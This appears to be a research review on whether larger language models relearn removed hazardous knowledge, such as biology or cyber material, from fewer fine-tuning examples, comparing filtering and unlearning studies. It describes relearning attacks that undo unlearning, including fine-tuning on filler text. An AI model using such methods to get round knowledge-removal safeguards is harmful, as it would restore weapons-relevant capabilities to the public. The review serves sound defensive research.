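# Do More Capable Models Relearn Removed Knowledge from Fewer Examples?

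## Relearning cost and the argument that it will fall

Knowledge removal is any method developers use to try to keep an AI language model from knowing about a chosen subject, usually one that could help someone do serious harm, such as biological weapons or breaking into computers. It matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so developers would rather it lacked the dangerous knowledge altogether. But the same person can also train the model on the missing subject. The relearning cost is the examples, tokens, steps or compute this takes, and the safety margin is the amount by which that cost exceeds what the person can supply.

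Researchers have measured relearning mostly on small models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team led by Kyle O'Brien kept biological-weapons knowledge out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models. If larger models relearn from less material, results from small models overstate how well large ones are protected against relearning.

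### Two ways to remove a subject

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a developer starts from random weights and adjusts them over billions or trillions of tokens so that the model gets better at predicting the next one. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Researchers often use a model's loss on medical text to estimate its medical knowledge, because loss changes smoothly even while a small model still scores at chance on exam questions. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

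In pretraining data filtering, a classifier scores every document in the training collection for how much it bears on the removed domain, and the developer deletes those above a threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. They left it to later work to measure how much of the lost accuracy fine-tuning would restore.

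In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) kept documents in place and removed only the medical tokens inside them, using medicine as a harmless proxy for a dangerous subject. They either skipped those tokens when updating the weights or skipped them and also replaced them with a placeholder. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from its training data, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reported. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without such measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor.

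Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the subject, so the developer doesn't have to pretrain a second one. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the unwanted text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common baseline, pushes the model's internal activations on that text towards a random direction while keeping those on other text roughly unchanged.

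### Why researchers measure the cost of bringing knowledge back

A model that fails a test after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the difference precisely. If nobody could guess a fact, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, unlearning has removed it if the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation, had the other answer been true. The condition is that the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) equals zero, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method and Y is the answer.

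Nobody can compute that for a real model, so they tested it indirectly. They divided sets of largely independent facts into five parts of 157 facts each, unlearned all five (mainly from Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters), then fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The four parts should barely help a model that never knew the fifth, so most of what comes back was still in the weights after unlearning. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for RMU, for a gradient-ascent method and for training on wrong answers.

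The result was different in one control, where they first taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Many unlearning benchmarks also teach the model invented facts this way, so good results on them probably overstate how well the method works.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, recovered removed knowledge with more loosely related text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Harry Potter text, made it unlearn that text, and then fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence naming Hermione Granger deleted. The model again produced her name in more than 70% of attempts after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. Hu and colleagues concluded that these methods suppress a model's output without removing the knowledge.

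Later work has changed the explanation in those two 2024 papers more than their finding. Hu's group attributed the recovery to related subject matter. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave every relearning set the same number of training steps and found that most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as character descriptions. Similar sentence form mattered more than topic. Paraphrasing the unwanted text into varied forms before unlearning made the knowledge harder to recover, so some of the fragility seems fixable. Standard methods remain weak, however. *RepSelect* (2026) tested the unlearning of a tendency (towards animal abuse) as well as knowledge, and one pass through the relearning data almost completely reversed the baseline methods' unlearning of the tendency.

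Filtered models differ because they mostly never learned the knowledge in the first place. O'Brien's team fine-tuned theirs on 300 million tokens of text from the removed domain, and performance rose but stayed well below that of the unfiltered model. Someone with enough data and compute can presumably teach a filtered model the subject, so whether removal "worked" depends on how much of each that requires.

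The number of steps a model takes to regain knowledge is hard to interpret alone because, as Deeb and Roger pointed out, it doesn't show whether the model was recalling or learning afresh. The usual remedy is a comparison model. Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, fine-tuned on medical papers until the model's loss matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. This parity target gets harder as models grow, since an unfiltered large model is better at medicine than an unfiltered small one. A fixed target is the same absolute level of performance for every model size, so the two kinds of target can lead to different conclusions about the effect of size.

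Any such number also depends on how strong the attack was. Deeb and Roger tested one defence designed to make fine-tuning harder, and it failed once they searched a wider range of training settings. A measured relearning cost is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a skilled person would need to recover the knowledge.

### The erosion argument

Sample efficiency is how little data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Write n(N, L) for the number of examples that a model with N parameters needs to reach loss L. One model is more sample-efficient than another if its n is smaller at the same L. The worry about future models then runs as follows:

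1. Larger models need fewer examples to learn new material: for a fixed L, n(N, L) falls as N rises.
2. This also holds when the new material belongs to a removed domain.
3. Removal does not grow stronger with size fast enough to make up the difference.
4. So the relearning cost falls as models grow, and the safety margin shrinks with it.

The argument that relearning will get easier assumes that the resources a person can supply stay constant. It also depends on whether relearning is measured in examples or compute. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times larger that needs half as many examples still takes five times the compute to retrain. The argument is strongest when relevant text is scarce and weaker when hardware is.

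Premise 1 is a claim about learning in general, and the evidence for it comes from training models of several sizes on the same data and comparing their learning curves. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes experiments that mixed small artificial tasks into pretraining text at controlled frequencies. On the more common tasks, the larger models differed only in needing fewer examples. When a task appeared about once per training batch, the smaller models stopped improving on it while the larger ones kept improving, which is a bigger difference than the premise needs. However, these experiments tested pretraining, and someone relearning a removed domain would fine-tune a model that has already been pretrained.

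Repeating a relearning test at several model sizes directly tests the claim about removed domains. Rathi and Radford did this, and their larger models needed fewer fine-tuning samples relative to pretraining compute. How the developer removed the subject also matters. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the examples, so its sample efficiency directly affects how much fine-tuning it needs. Fine-tuning an unlearned model mostly uncovers knowledge that is already there (the filler-text result is hard to explain otherwise), so how quickly the model learns new things may matter little.

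Premise 3 depends on what removal achieves at each model size, and the evidence on unlearning tends to support it. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested Qwen models of several sizes and found the larger ones harder to unlearn. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that larger models reproduced the target text better before unlearning but ended up in a similar range afterwards, and that extra size mainly helped them keep their other abilities. Neither result shows removal getting stronger with size. However, both papers measured forgetting, and a model's score after unlearning is a poor predictor of its relearning cost.

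### The case that filtering gets stronger

Rathi and Radford hold nearly the opposite view, that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They trained filtered and unfiltered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the filtered model's compute if the filtering removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 if it removed whole documents. Both gaps grew with model size.

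If that continued, premise 3 would be doubtful, at least for filtering. But the 7,000 figure describes how far behind a filtered model starts before fine-tuning, while the erosion argument is about how fast it then catches up. A larger model could start further behind and still need fewer examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts twice as far from the target as a smaller model but makes three times as much progress per example. Its relearning cost would then be a third lower.

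Rathi and Radford allow that the trend may not last. Scaling could be "U-shaped", with sufficiently capable models learning the removed domain from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool places in the prompt. O'Brien (2026) goes further. Looking back on his own paper, he wrote that he may have been too optimistic, and that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He gave this as a judgement, without a measurement across model sizes. Part of his reason was that models have become far more useful to people who already have the relevant data, which would be a concern even if relearning never became easier.

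### Relearning and working it out

Relearning requires material that bears on the removed domain or unlocks it, but a capable model might instead reconstruct the missing knowledge from what it still knows. A commenter on O'Brien's original announcement of *Deep Ignorance* suggested that a model that keeps its general science and problem-solving ability might derive the filtered knowledge from first principles, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to cripple those abilities too. Relearning cost doesn't capture this risk, because the model is given no examples.

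Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested something close to it. They used unlearning to remove 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, from three models, then set programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. The models could run code and revise after failures. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. Of the 12 algorithms with the easier ratings, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but none of the 6 harder ones were.

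Because unlearning tends to hide knowledge, some of the successes may have been recall, and Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on reinvention for these models. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures don't show that much larger models would fail. Algorithms also suit reasoning unusually well, because a program can check its own answer. A founding date or a laboratory measurement can't be derived that way, so a removed domain made up largely of such facts should be harder to reconstruct. Step-by-step hints sharply improved the results, and two of the three models then recovered all 20 algorithms at least once. But these hints are material from the removed domain, so a model that uses them is learning from its prompt.

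## Relearning tests repeated at several model sizes

Two pairs of researchers, Rathi and Radford (January 2026) and Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), have tested how language models of several sizes relearn medical knowledge that was removed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models were easier to retrain, while Glarou and Jaggi found that the retraining needed to undo one removal method rose more than fivefold with model size. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the two papers' different units. A more awkward problem is that a model can pass the usual test of relearned medicine without getting any better at medical questions.

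### Fine-tuning to parity

Rathi and Radford pretrained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. At each size, they made an unfiltered model and four versions with medical knowledge removed. One version used document filtering, one used RMU, and two used token filtering. Of those two, one used loss masking, which only leaves the medical tokens out of the loss, and the other used token removal, which also replaces them.

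They then fine-tuned each version on PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers, until it matched the unfiltered model. They tried a range of learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and kept the one that took the fewest steps.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning to relearn the removed knowledge, as a share of pretraining compute, and this share fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, reaching parity took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. The RMU model started with a loss about three times that of the token-removal model, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps.

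This is what the erosion argument predicts, provided that a share of pretraining compute is the right thing to count.

### A second test, counted in tokens

Glarou and Jaggi reused most of this design, including the architecture, the web pages and the PubMed target, at four sizes from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They reported how many fine-tuning tokens relearning took, averaged over three fine-tuning runs per model, though they pretrained each model only once. They tested document filtering, token removal, RMU and their own method, suppression during pretraining, which at every fiftieth step trains the model to predict medical text worse.

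Millions of PubMed tokens needed to reach parity:

| Removal method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token removal | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi raised the share of tokens that token removal hides from 15% to 20% and cut the strength of suppression by 40%, to keep the models' general performance comparable. The amount of retraining needed to undo token removal had been flat between 224 and 521 million parameters, so its rise at the largest size may be due to the heavier filtering. The changed settings are less likely to explain the rise for suppression, because the amount of retraining needed had already quadrupled by 521 million parameters and the later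 change made the method weaker.

The downward drift for document filtering may be real, but these numbers are too coarse to establish it. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so parity took about three steps at the smallest size and two and a half at the largest. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, made a bigger difference. The models in the table used Muon. When Glarou and Jaggi switched to AdamW, which Rathi and Radford had used, the document-filtered model with 113 million parameters needed 0.27 million tokens, twice as many as with Muon. With AdamW, the number of tokens needed fell to 0.19 million at 224 million parameters, based on a single run at each size.

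### The same costs in three units

Suppose that D fine-tuning tokens bring a model with N parameters to parity, and that pretraining used 20N tokens. Then:

- share of pretraining = D / 20N
- fine-tuning compute = 6ND

With document filtering, the smallest model needed 0.13 million tokens to relearn the removed knowledge, or 0.006% of the roughly 2.3 billion tokens it was pretrained on. The largest needed 0.10 million, or 0.0005% of about 20.6 billion. Fine-tuning compute rose from about 9 × 10¹³ operations to 6 × 10¹⁴. Whether relearning took less at the larger size therefore depends on the unit, because the number of tokens fell slightly and their share of pretraining tokens fell twelvefold, but compute rose sevenfold.

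The same arithmetic for all four methods gives these changes between 113 million and 1,030 million parameters, a ninefold increase in size:

| Removal method | Tokens | Share of pretraining | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | × 0.8 | ÷ 12 | × 7 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | × 0.9 | ÷ 10 | × 8 |
| Token removal | × 1.4 | ÷ 6 | × 13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | × 5.4 | ÷ 1.7 | × 49 |

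Even suppression took a smaller share of pretraining to undo in the larger model (0.010%, compared with 0.017% in the smaller one), although undoing it took five times the text and 49 times the compute. By Rathi and Radford's measure, suppression would count as getting easier to undo as models grow.

More generally, if D grows in proportion to Nᵃ, the share changes as Nᵃ⁻¹ and the compute as Nᵃ⁺¹. For any a between 0 and 1, larger models need more tokens and more compute but a smaller share of pretraining. A falling share therefore shows only that a is below 1. Pretraining tokens grew 30-fold between Rathi and Radford's smallest and largest models, so the tokens needed for parity could have grown 20-fold and the share would still have fallen.

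The share shows how much cheaper relearning is than training a whole model from scratch, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't pay for pretraining. That person has to find the text and rent the hardware, and neither is much of an obstacle at these sizes. Relearning takes 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and suppression raises that to about twenty novels. A single high-end AI chip could process either amount in a minute or so.

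The choice of denominator may also explain a disagreement with a study of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters and measured the compute needed to return to parity. Both the compute and the share of pretraining tokens rose with model size, and they noted that the rising share was contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found.

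However, all their models were pretrained on the same amount of data, whatever their size. This fixes the denominator, so the share changes as Nᵃ, whereas in the medical tests it changes as Nᵃ⁻¹. The two studies could have had the same a and still reported opposite trends.

Their compute figures also suggest that a isn't constant. Between 150 and 650 million parameters, the compute for recovering sequence prediction rose 9 to 16 times while the parameters rose 4.3 times, so the tokens needed must have risen two- to fourfold. From 650 million to 3 billion, compute rose 3 to 6 times and parameters 4.6 times, so the tokens needed may not have risen at all. This last compute estimate has a wide range because Maiwald and colleagues scored only four checkpoints of the largest model.

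### A target that moves

Both medical tests stopped at parity. Write U(N) for the medical loss of an unfiltered model with N parameters, and let n(N, L), from the erosion argument, now count the fine-tuning tokens that a filtered model needs to reach loss L. The two kinds of target are:

- parity cost = n(N, U(N))
- fixed cost = n(N, L\*), with the same L\* at every size

U(N) falls as N grows, so the larger model has further to go. If it also learns faster, the two effects work against each other and the parity cost shows only the net result. For a small model s and a big model b, the change in parity cost splits into two factors:

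n(b, U(b)) / n(s, U(s)) = [n(b, U(s)) / n(s, U(s))] × [n(b, U(b)) / n(b, U(s))]

The first bracket is the change in the number of examples needed to reach a fixed target, here the small model's own parity level. The second is the increase in that number due to the big model's stricter target, and it can't be less than 1. For document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's test, the left-hand side is about 0.8 between the smallest and largest models, so the first bracket must be 0.8 or less. The number of examples needed to reach a fixed target therefore falls with model size, which is premise 1 of the erosion argument, even though the number needed to reach parity is nearly flat. For suppression, the left-hand side is 5.4, which is compatible with either a rise or a fall at a fixed target.

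(If the big model is already better than U(s) before any fine-tuning, its fixed cost is zero and the split no longer works.)

That case seems to occur in practice. Before fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters matched the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so the matching unfiltered model would have about 1.8 billion ÷ √30, or 330 million, parameters. The large filtered model therefore needs no fine-tuning to meet any target that an unfiltered model of that size can meet. A document-filtered model with 330 million parameters would still need fine-tuning to meet the same targets.

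Token removal left much more to relearn. With its 7,000-fold compute slowdown, the largest model performs only as well as an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, so it would still be some way short of most fixed targets.

The starting losses in Glarou and Jaggi's test are consistent with this. On PubMed text, the document-filtered model's loss began 0.23 above that of its unfiltered counterpart at 521 million parameters and 0.21 above at 1,030 million. This gap barely changed with size, but the unfiltered model's loss fell, so the larger filtered model began closer to any fixed loss target.

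This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models fall further behind as they grow. They measured the gap in compute, and because loss improves more slowly as compute rises, closing a constant gap in loss takes an ever larger multiple of compute.

In the protein models, the gap between unfiltered and filtered models widened with each step up in size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The relearning effort that Maiwald and colleagues measured therefore rose partly because larger filtered models had to match better unfiltered ones.

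A fixed target seems more relevant to safety than parity with an unfiltered model, because a person seeking dangerous knowledge needs some absolute level of help, whether or not the filtered model matches its unfiltered counterpart. But small models may be unable to reach that level however much text they get, in which case a fixed-target test on them yields no number. A parity test can yield a number at every model size, which makes it convenient for research, but that number is easy to misread as a measure of danger.

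### Why RMU comes last in one test and not in the other

RMU was the easiest method to undo in the earlier test, but in the later one it took 1.3 to 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, mainly because the two tests used different starting models. Rathi and Radford treated RMU as an alternative to filtering, so they applied it to models that had been pretrained on the medical text, and fine-tuning only had to recover that knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models that they had already filtered. Fine-tuning then had to make up for the filtered text as well as undo RMU, so it could hardly take less than it would after filtering alone.

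At every model size, relearning took only 0.04 or 0.05 million more tokens after filtering and RMU than after filtering alone, or about one extra fine-tuning step. In the largest model, RMU had raised the PubMed loss to about 4 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.2 for filtering alone, and that extra step was enough to make up the difference.

The trend with size differed too. As models grew, RMU weakened faster than filtering in the first test, but the two changed almost in parallel in the second. Some of RMU's steep decline in the first test could come from settings that suited the smaller models better. Rathi and Radford used the same RMU strength and the same 1,000 steps at every size, even as pretraining grew 30-fold. Glarou and Jaggi pointed out that the typical size of a model's activations varies between models, so a fixed strength amounts to a different intervention in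 each. They retuned RMU for each model and let its supply of medical text grow with pretraining.

Even so, RMU on its own may actually become less effective as models get larger. A stricter parity target doesn't make relearning harder for a larger unlearned model, because its weights already contain the knowledge needed to meet that target.

The tests also differ in how much more token removal hinders relearning than document filtering does. The factor was nearly 9 in the first test, at 1.8 billion parameters, and about 2 in the second, at 1.03 billion. In the first, Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance missed medical documents against wrongly deleted ones. In the second, Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99% of medical documents, though this meant that more than half of what it deleted wasn't medical. A more thorough document filter leaves less for token removal to improve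 on, so the difference may be due more to the filters than to the sizes of the models.

### Matching the text without relearning the subject

Three fine-tuning steps apparently didn't teach the model medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured their models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions, averaged over four sets of questions. At 521 million parameters, the document-filtered model's loss on those answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. The gap was 1.54 when the filtered model's PubMed loss reached parity. The two smaller filtered models had also become slightly worse at the medical questions by the time they caught up on PubMed text.

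The models probably learned the format of biomedical papers, including their section headings, citations and stock phrases. They had been pretrained on educational web pages, where that format is presumably rare. The target is the unfiltered model's loss, which is higher because the format is unfamiliar to that model too. A filtered model can therefore make up for missing medical content by getting better at the format, and a small improvement is enough to close a gap of 0.2.

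In a test without this shortcut, relearning took far more data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. They then fine-tuned it on a mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 85 million biology tokens, or 92 million when they had also filtered out neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. When they used RMU instead of filtering to remove the knowledge, relearning took 13 million.

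Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model of similar size needed 0.12 million tokens, about 700 times fewer. Shilov and colleagues used about six times as many tokens from the removed domain in each step, which could account for a factor of six. Other differences in how the two groups set up fine-tuning may account for more. But the Wikipedia model had already learned the format of encyclopedia articles, so it had mostly the biology left to learn. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the full collection, or about 137 million. Relearning it took more than 60% as much text as the filter had removed.

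In the medical test, document-filtered models needed nearly the same amount of retraining at every size. That result therefore probably reflects how quickly models of different sizes pick up a style of writing, and is weak evidence about how quickly they would relearn a subject.

The RMU result has the same weakness. At 521 million parameters, RMU had raised the gap on medical answers to 5.35. By the time fine-tuning brought the model to parity on PubMed, the gap had fallen to 1.63, about the level of the document-filtered model. Fine-tuning had undone the effect of RMU and left the underlying filtered model largely unchanged.

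The rise for suppression is better supported, because those models did recover some ability to answer medical questions on the way to parity. At 521 million parameters, the gap on medical answers fell from 5.33 to 2.32. But Glarou and Jaggi also ran longer attacks, with up to 16 million tokens, on their two largest models. By the end, the suppressed models did about as well on medical questions as the token-removal models, although reaching parity on PubMed text had taken nine times as many tokens at both sizes. Suppression still had an advantage over document filtering, which was greater at the larger size.

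### The 300-million-token result

The same distinction between text and questions helps explain why the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 3,000 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed for parity. O'Brien's team scored their models on questions about the removed domain, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. In their announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, they count a model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after fine-tuning. Tested this way on medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models would still have counted as resistant when they reached parity on PubMed.

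A second experiment in *Deep Ignorance* supports the idea that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge. Fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve their performance on questions about the removed domain. The same fine-tuning quickly undid the protection of an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, much as training on filler text undid unlearning in the Harry Potter test.

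The tests also differed in other ways that would raise the number of tokens needed. O'Brien's team trained with a single learning rate, while both pairs who worked on medicine searched for the rate that relearned fastest. The team acknowledged that other attacks would probably have recovered more knowledge. Since their models never reached parity, this attack would need more than 305 million tokens, though a better one might need fewer.

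The result also can't be added to the medical tests as a data point for a larger model. The subject and scoring were different, and the model was trained on 80 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for the models in the medical tests. The team trained only one model size and listed scaling trends as future work.

They were also cautious about how much protection 300 million tokens gives. They argued that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand at little extra cost. They expected good text to be harder to get than compute, since the makers of the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity benchmark they drew on estimated that its questions and documents cost more than $200,000. If they are right, the safety margin depends more on the number of examples than on the cost of compute.

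### Extending the trends to large models

The trends in Glarou and Jaggi's results can't be extrapolated to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 1,600 times larger than the largest model in the medical tests. Between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, the tokens needed for parity changed roughly as N⁻⁰·¹ for document filtering and N⁰·⁷⁶ for suppression. At 3 trillion parameters, those exponents would give about 50,000 tokens for document filtering, little more than a single fine-tuning step, and about 900 million for suppression. But the exponents come from four model sizes spanning a factor of nine, with different settings at the last size, and the projection covers a further factor of 2,900.

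Medicine is also an imperfect stand-in for a dangerous subject because it is broad, common, and overlaps heavily with the biology that the models were meant to keep. Glarou and Jaggi had to delete a fifth of all their pretraining text to remove nearly all the medical text. Text on weapons would be a far smaller part of any web collection, and what makes it dangerous may be a few precise details. Average loss weights every token equally, so a model could match an unfiltered one on that average and still lack those details, or learn them while its average loss was still well above the unfiltered model's. The tests with several sizes of text model all used a level of loss as their endpoint, and the large test with questions covered only one size.

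## How model size changes the data needed for fine-tuning

The medical tests mainly measured how quickly models picked up the style of biomedical papers. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning cover larger models, and some of them test individual facts, so they offer another check on whether larger models learn from fewer examples. Larger models need far fewer examples than smaller ones when pretraining has already taught them something close to the new material. The difference is smaller when the material is completely new to them, and in some tests there is none.

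### The transfer law

The best-known estimate comes from computer code. At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on programs written in Python. They trained a second set of models, of the same sizes, on Python alone. Comparing the two sets gave the amount of Python that the English pretraining had been worth. When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

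D_T = k · (D_F)ᵅ · Nᵝ

- D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, in characters of Python.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary.
- D_T is the "effective data transferred": the additional Python, in characters, that a model of the same size trained only on Python would have needed to reach the same loss.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For models pretrained on English, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

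Take a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 30 million characters of Python. The formula gives a D_T of about 330 million characters. With ten times as many parameters and the same Python, D_T is 10⁰·³⁸, or 2.4, times higher. But suppose the larger model only has to match the smaller one's 330 million. It then needs about 230,000 characters of Python, which is 129 times less. (Hernandez and colleagues treat β as twice α, which makes the saving a round 100 times.)

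Equal values of D_T don't always mean equal performance, because each value compares a model with another of the same size. However, when Python was scarce, the models trained only on Python stopped improving with size, so equal D_T does mean roughly equal loss. The 129-fold saving is therefore close to the saving in text needed to reach the same loss. Training a model with ten times the parameters on 1/129 of the text takes about a thirteenth of the compute per pass through the data, so retraining the larger model would need less compute as well as less text.

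### Less related material, smaller saving

The saving is so large mainly because extra Python raises D_T only slightly. Doubling the fine-tuning data raises it by only 13%, so matching even the modest 2.4-fold gain from a larger model takes 129 times as much Python.

The exponent α reflects how closely the pretraining text is related to the new material, with lower values meaning closer. When Hernandez and colleagues made half of the pretraining data code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 while β stayed at 0.38. A tenfold larger model saves a factor of 10 to the power β/α, which depends heavily on α:

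| Pretraining data | α | Reduction in fine-tuning data for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| English and other programming languages | 0.096 | about 9,000 times |
| English only | 0.18 | about 130 times |
| Less related (invented value) | 0.5 | about 6 times |
| Hardly related (invented value) | 1 | 2.4 times |

Filtering should move a model down this table, since it deletes the text most closely related to the removed domain. Larger models would still need less fine-tuning data, but the advantage could be closer to 6 times than 130 times. This assumes β stays the same for more distant material. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends only on the type of model and the material it is learning, though they based this on just two pretraining mixtures.

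Their English text probably also contained some Python, so Python wasn't strictly a removed domain. To check how much this mattered, they added Python amounting to 0.3% of the text, about the amount needed to explain the larger models' head start. If stray Python had fully explained the head start, this addition should have doubled it. The head start grew 4.5 times instead, so they concluded that most of the original head start had come from English.

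The formula stopped working when Python data was plentiful. The smallest pretrained models then ended up worse than models trained only on Python, as if pretraining had left their weights too fixed to adapt. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification and thought that large models might behave differently. They barely tuned the fine-tuning settings, though, and better settings might have removed the effect. If ossification does disappear with size, a relearning test that gives a small filtered model a lot of text could make filtering look more durable than it would be in a large model.

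Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the distance between pretraining and new material more directly. Barnett fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 15 points in its pretraining and estimated a "transfer gap", the disadvantage that would remain however long the same pretraining continued. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. It was by far the largest, at 2.57, for an invented encyclopedia about a fictional universe, which is the closest of Barnett's datasets to a subject the model has never seen.

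The gap doesn't measure only unfamiliarity. A cat's genome had a gap of only 0.55, less than half that of a statistics textbook, and Barnett attributed this to the genome having few patterns for a model to learn. Barnett had also planned to vary model size but dropped that plan because the experiments would have cost too much.

### How much the model has already learned

A second formula separates what a model learned in pretraining from what fine-tuning adds. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters on translation, summarization and following instructions, using between 200 and 1.6 million examples. With few examples, the loss fell slowly. With more, it settled into the steady decline that other researchers had described. Both phases fit

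L(D) = B / (D_l + Dᵝ) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited examples, B sets how high the loss starts, and β is how quickly examples help (a different β from the one in the transfer law). D_l is the pre-learned data size. It represents how much relevant data the model has in effect already seen. While Dᵝ is small compared with D_l, new examples add little to what the model has, and the loss barely moves.

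Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples needed to reach a fixed target L\*:

D = (B / (L\* − E) − D_l)^(1/β)

Removing a domain should lower D_l, which can greatly increase the number of fine-tuning examples needed. If, to use invented numbers, β is 0.5 and B / (L\* − E) is 1,000, a model with a D_l of 900 needs 100², or 10,000, examples. If removal lowers D_l to zero, the model needs a million. If related subjects keep D_l at 500, it needs 250,000.

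The last case is probably the most like real filtering. A model trained without medical text still learns biology, and some of that helps with medicine. A larger model presumably learns more biology from the same text, so its D_l for medicine would be higher, and it would need fewer examples to reach a fixed target even if it were no better at learning new material. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the larger document-filtered model did start closer to any fixed loss. Lin and colleagues' formula can't show how strong this effect is, because they fitted it to each model separately and left the role of model size to later work.

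D_l is harder to interpret after unlearning, because unlearning can raise the loss without removing the knowledge, as the quick recovery of Rathi and Radford's RMU models suggests. The formula would give a low D_l for a model with a high starting loss, even if the model still had the knowledge.

Lin and colleagues also found evidence that a model's size doesn't determine how well fine-tuning works. Across their 30 models, the correlation between size and performance after full fine-tuning was 0.36 for translation, −0.24 for summarization and −0.21 for following instructions. The models came from many families and differed in design and pretraining data, so larger models may still have an advantage within a family. But a developer can't tell from a model's parameter count how many examples it will need to relearn removed knowledge.

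### Larger models memorise faster

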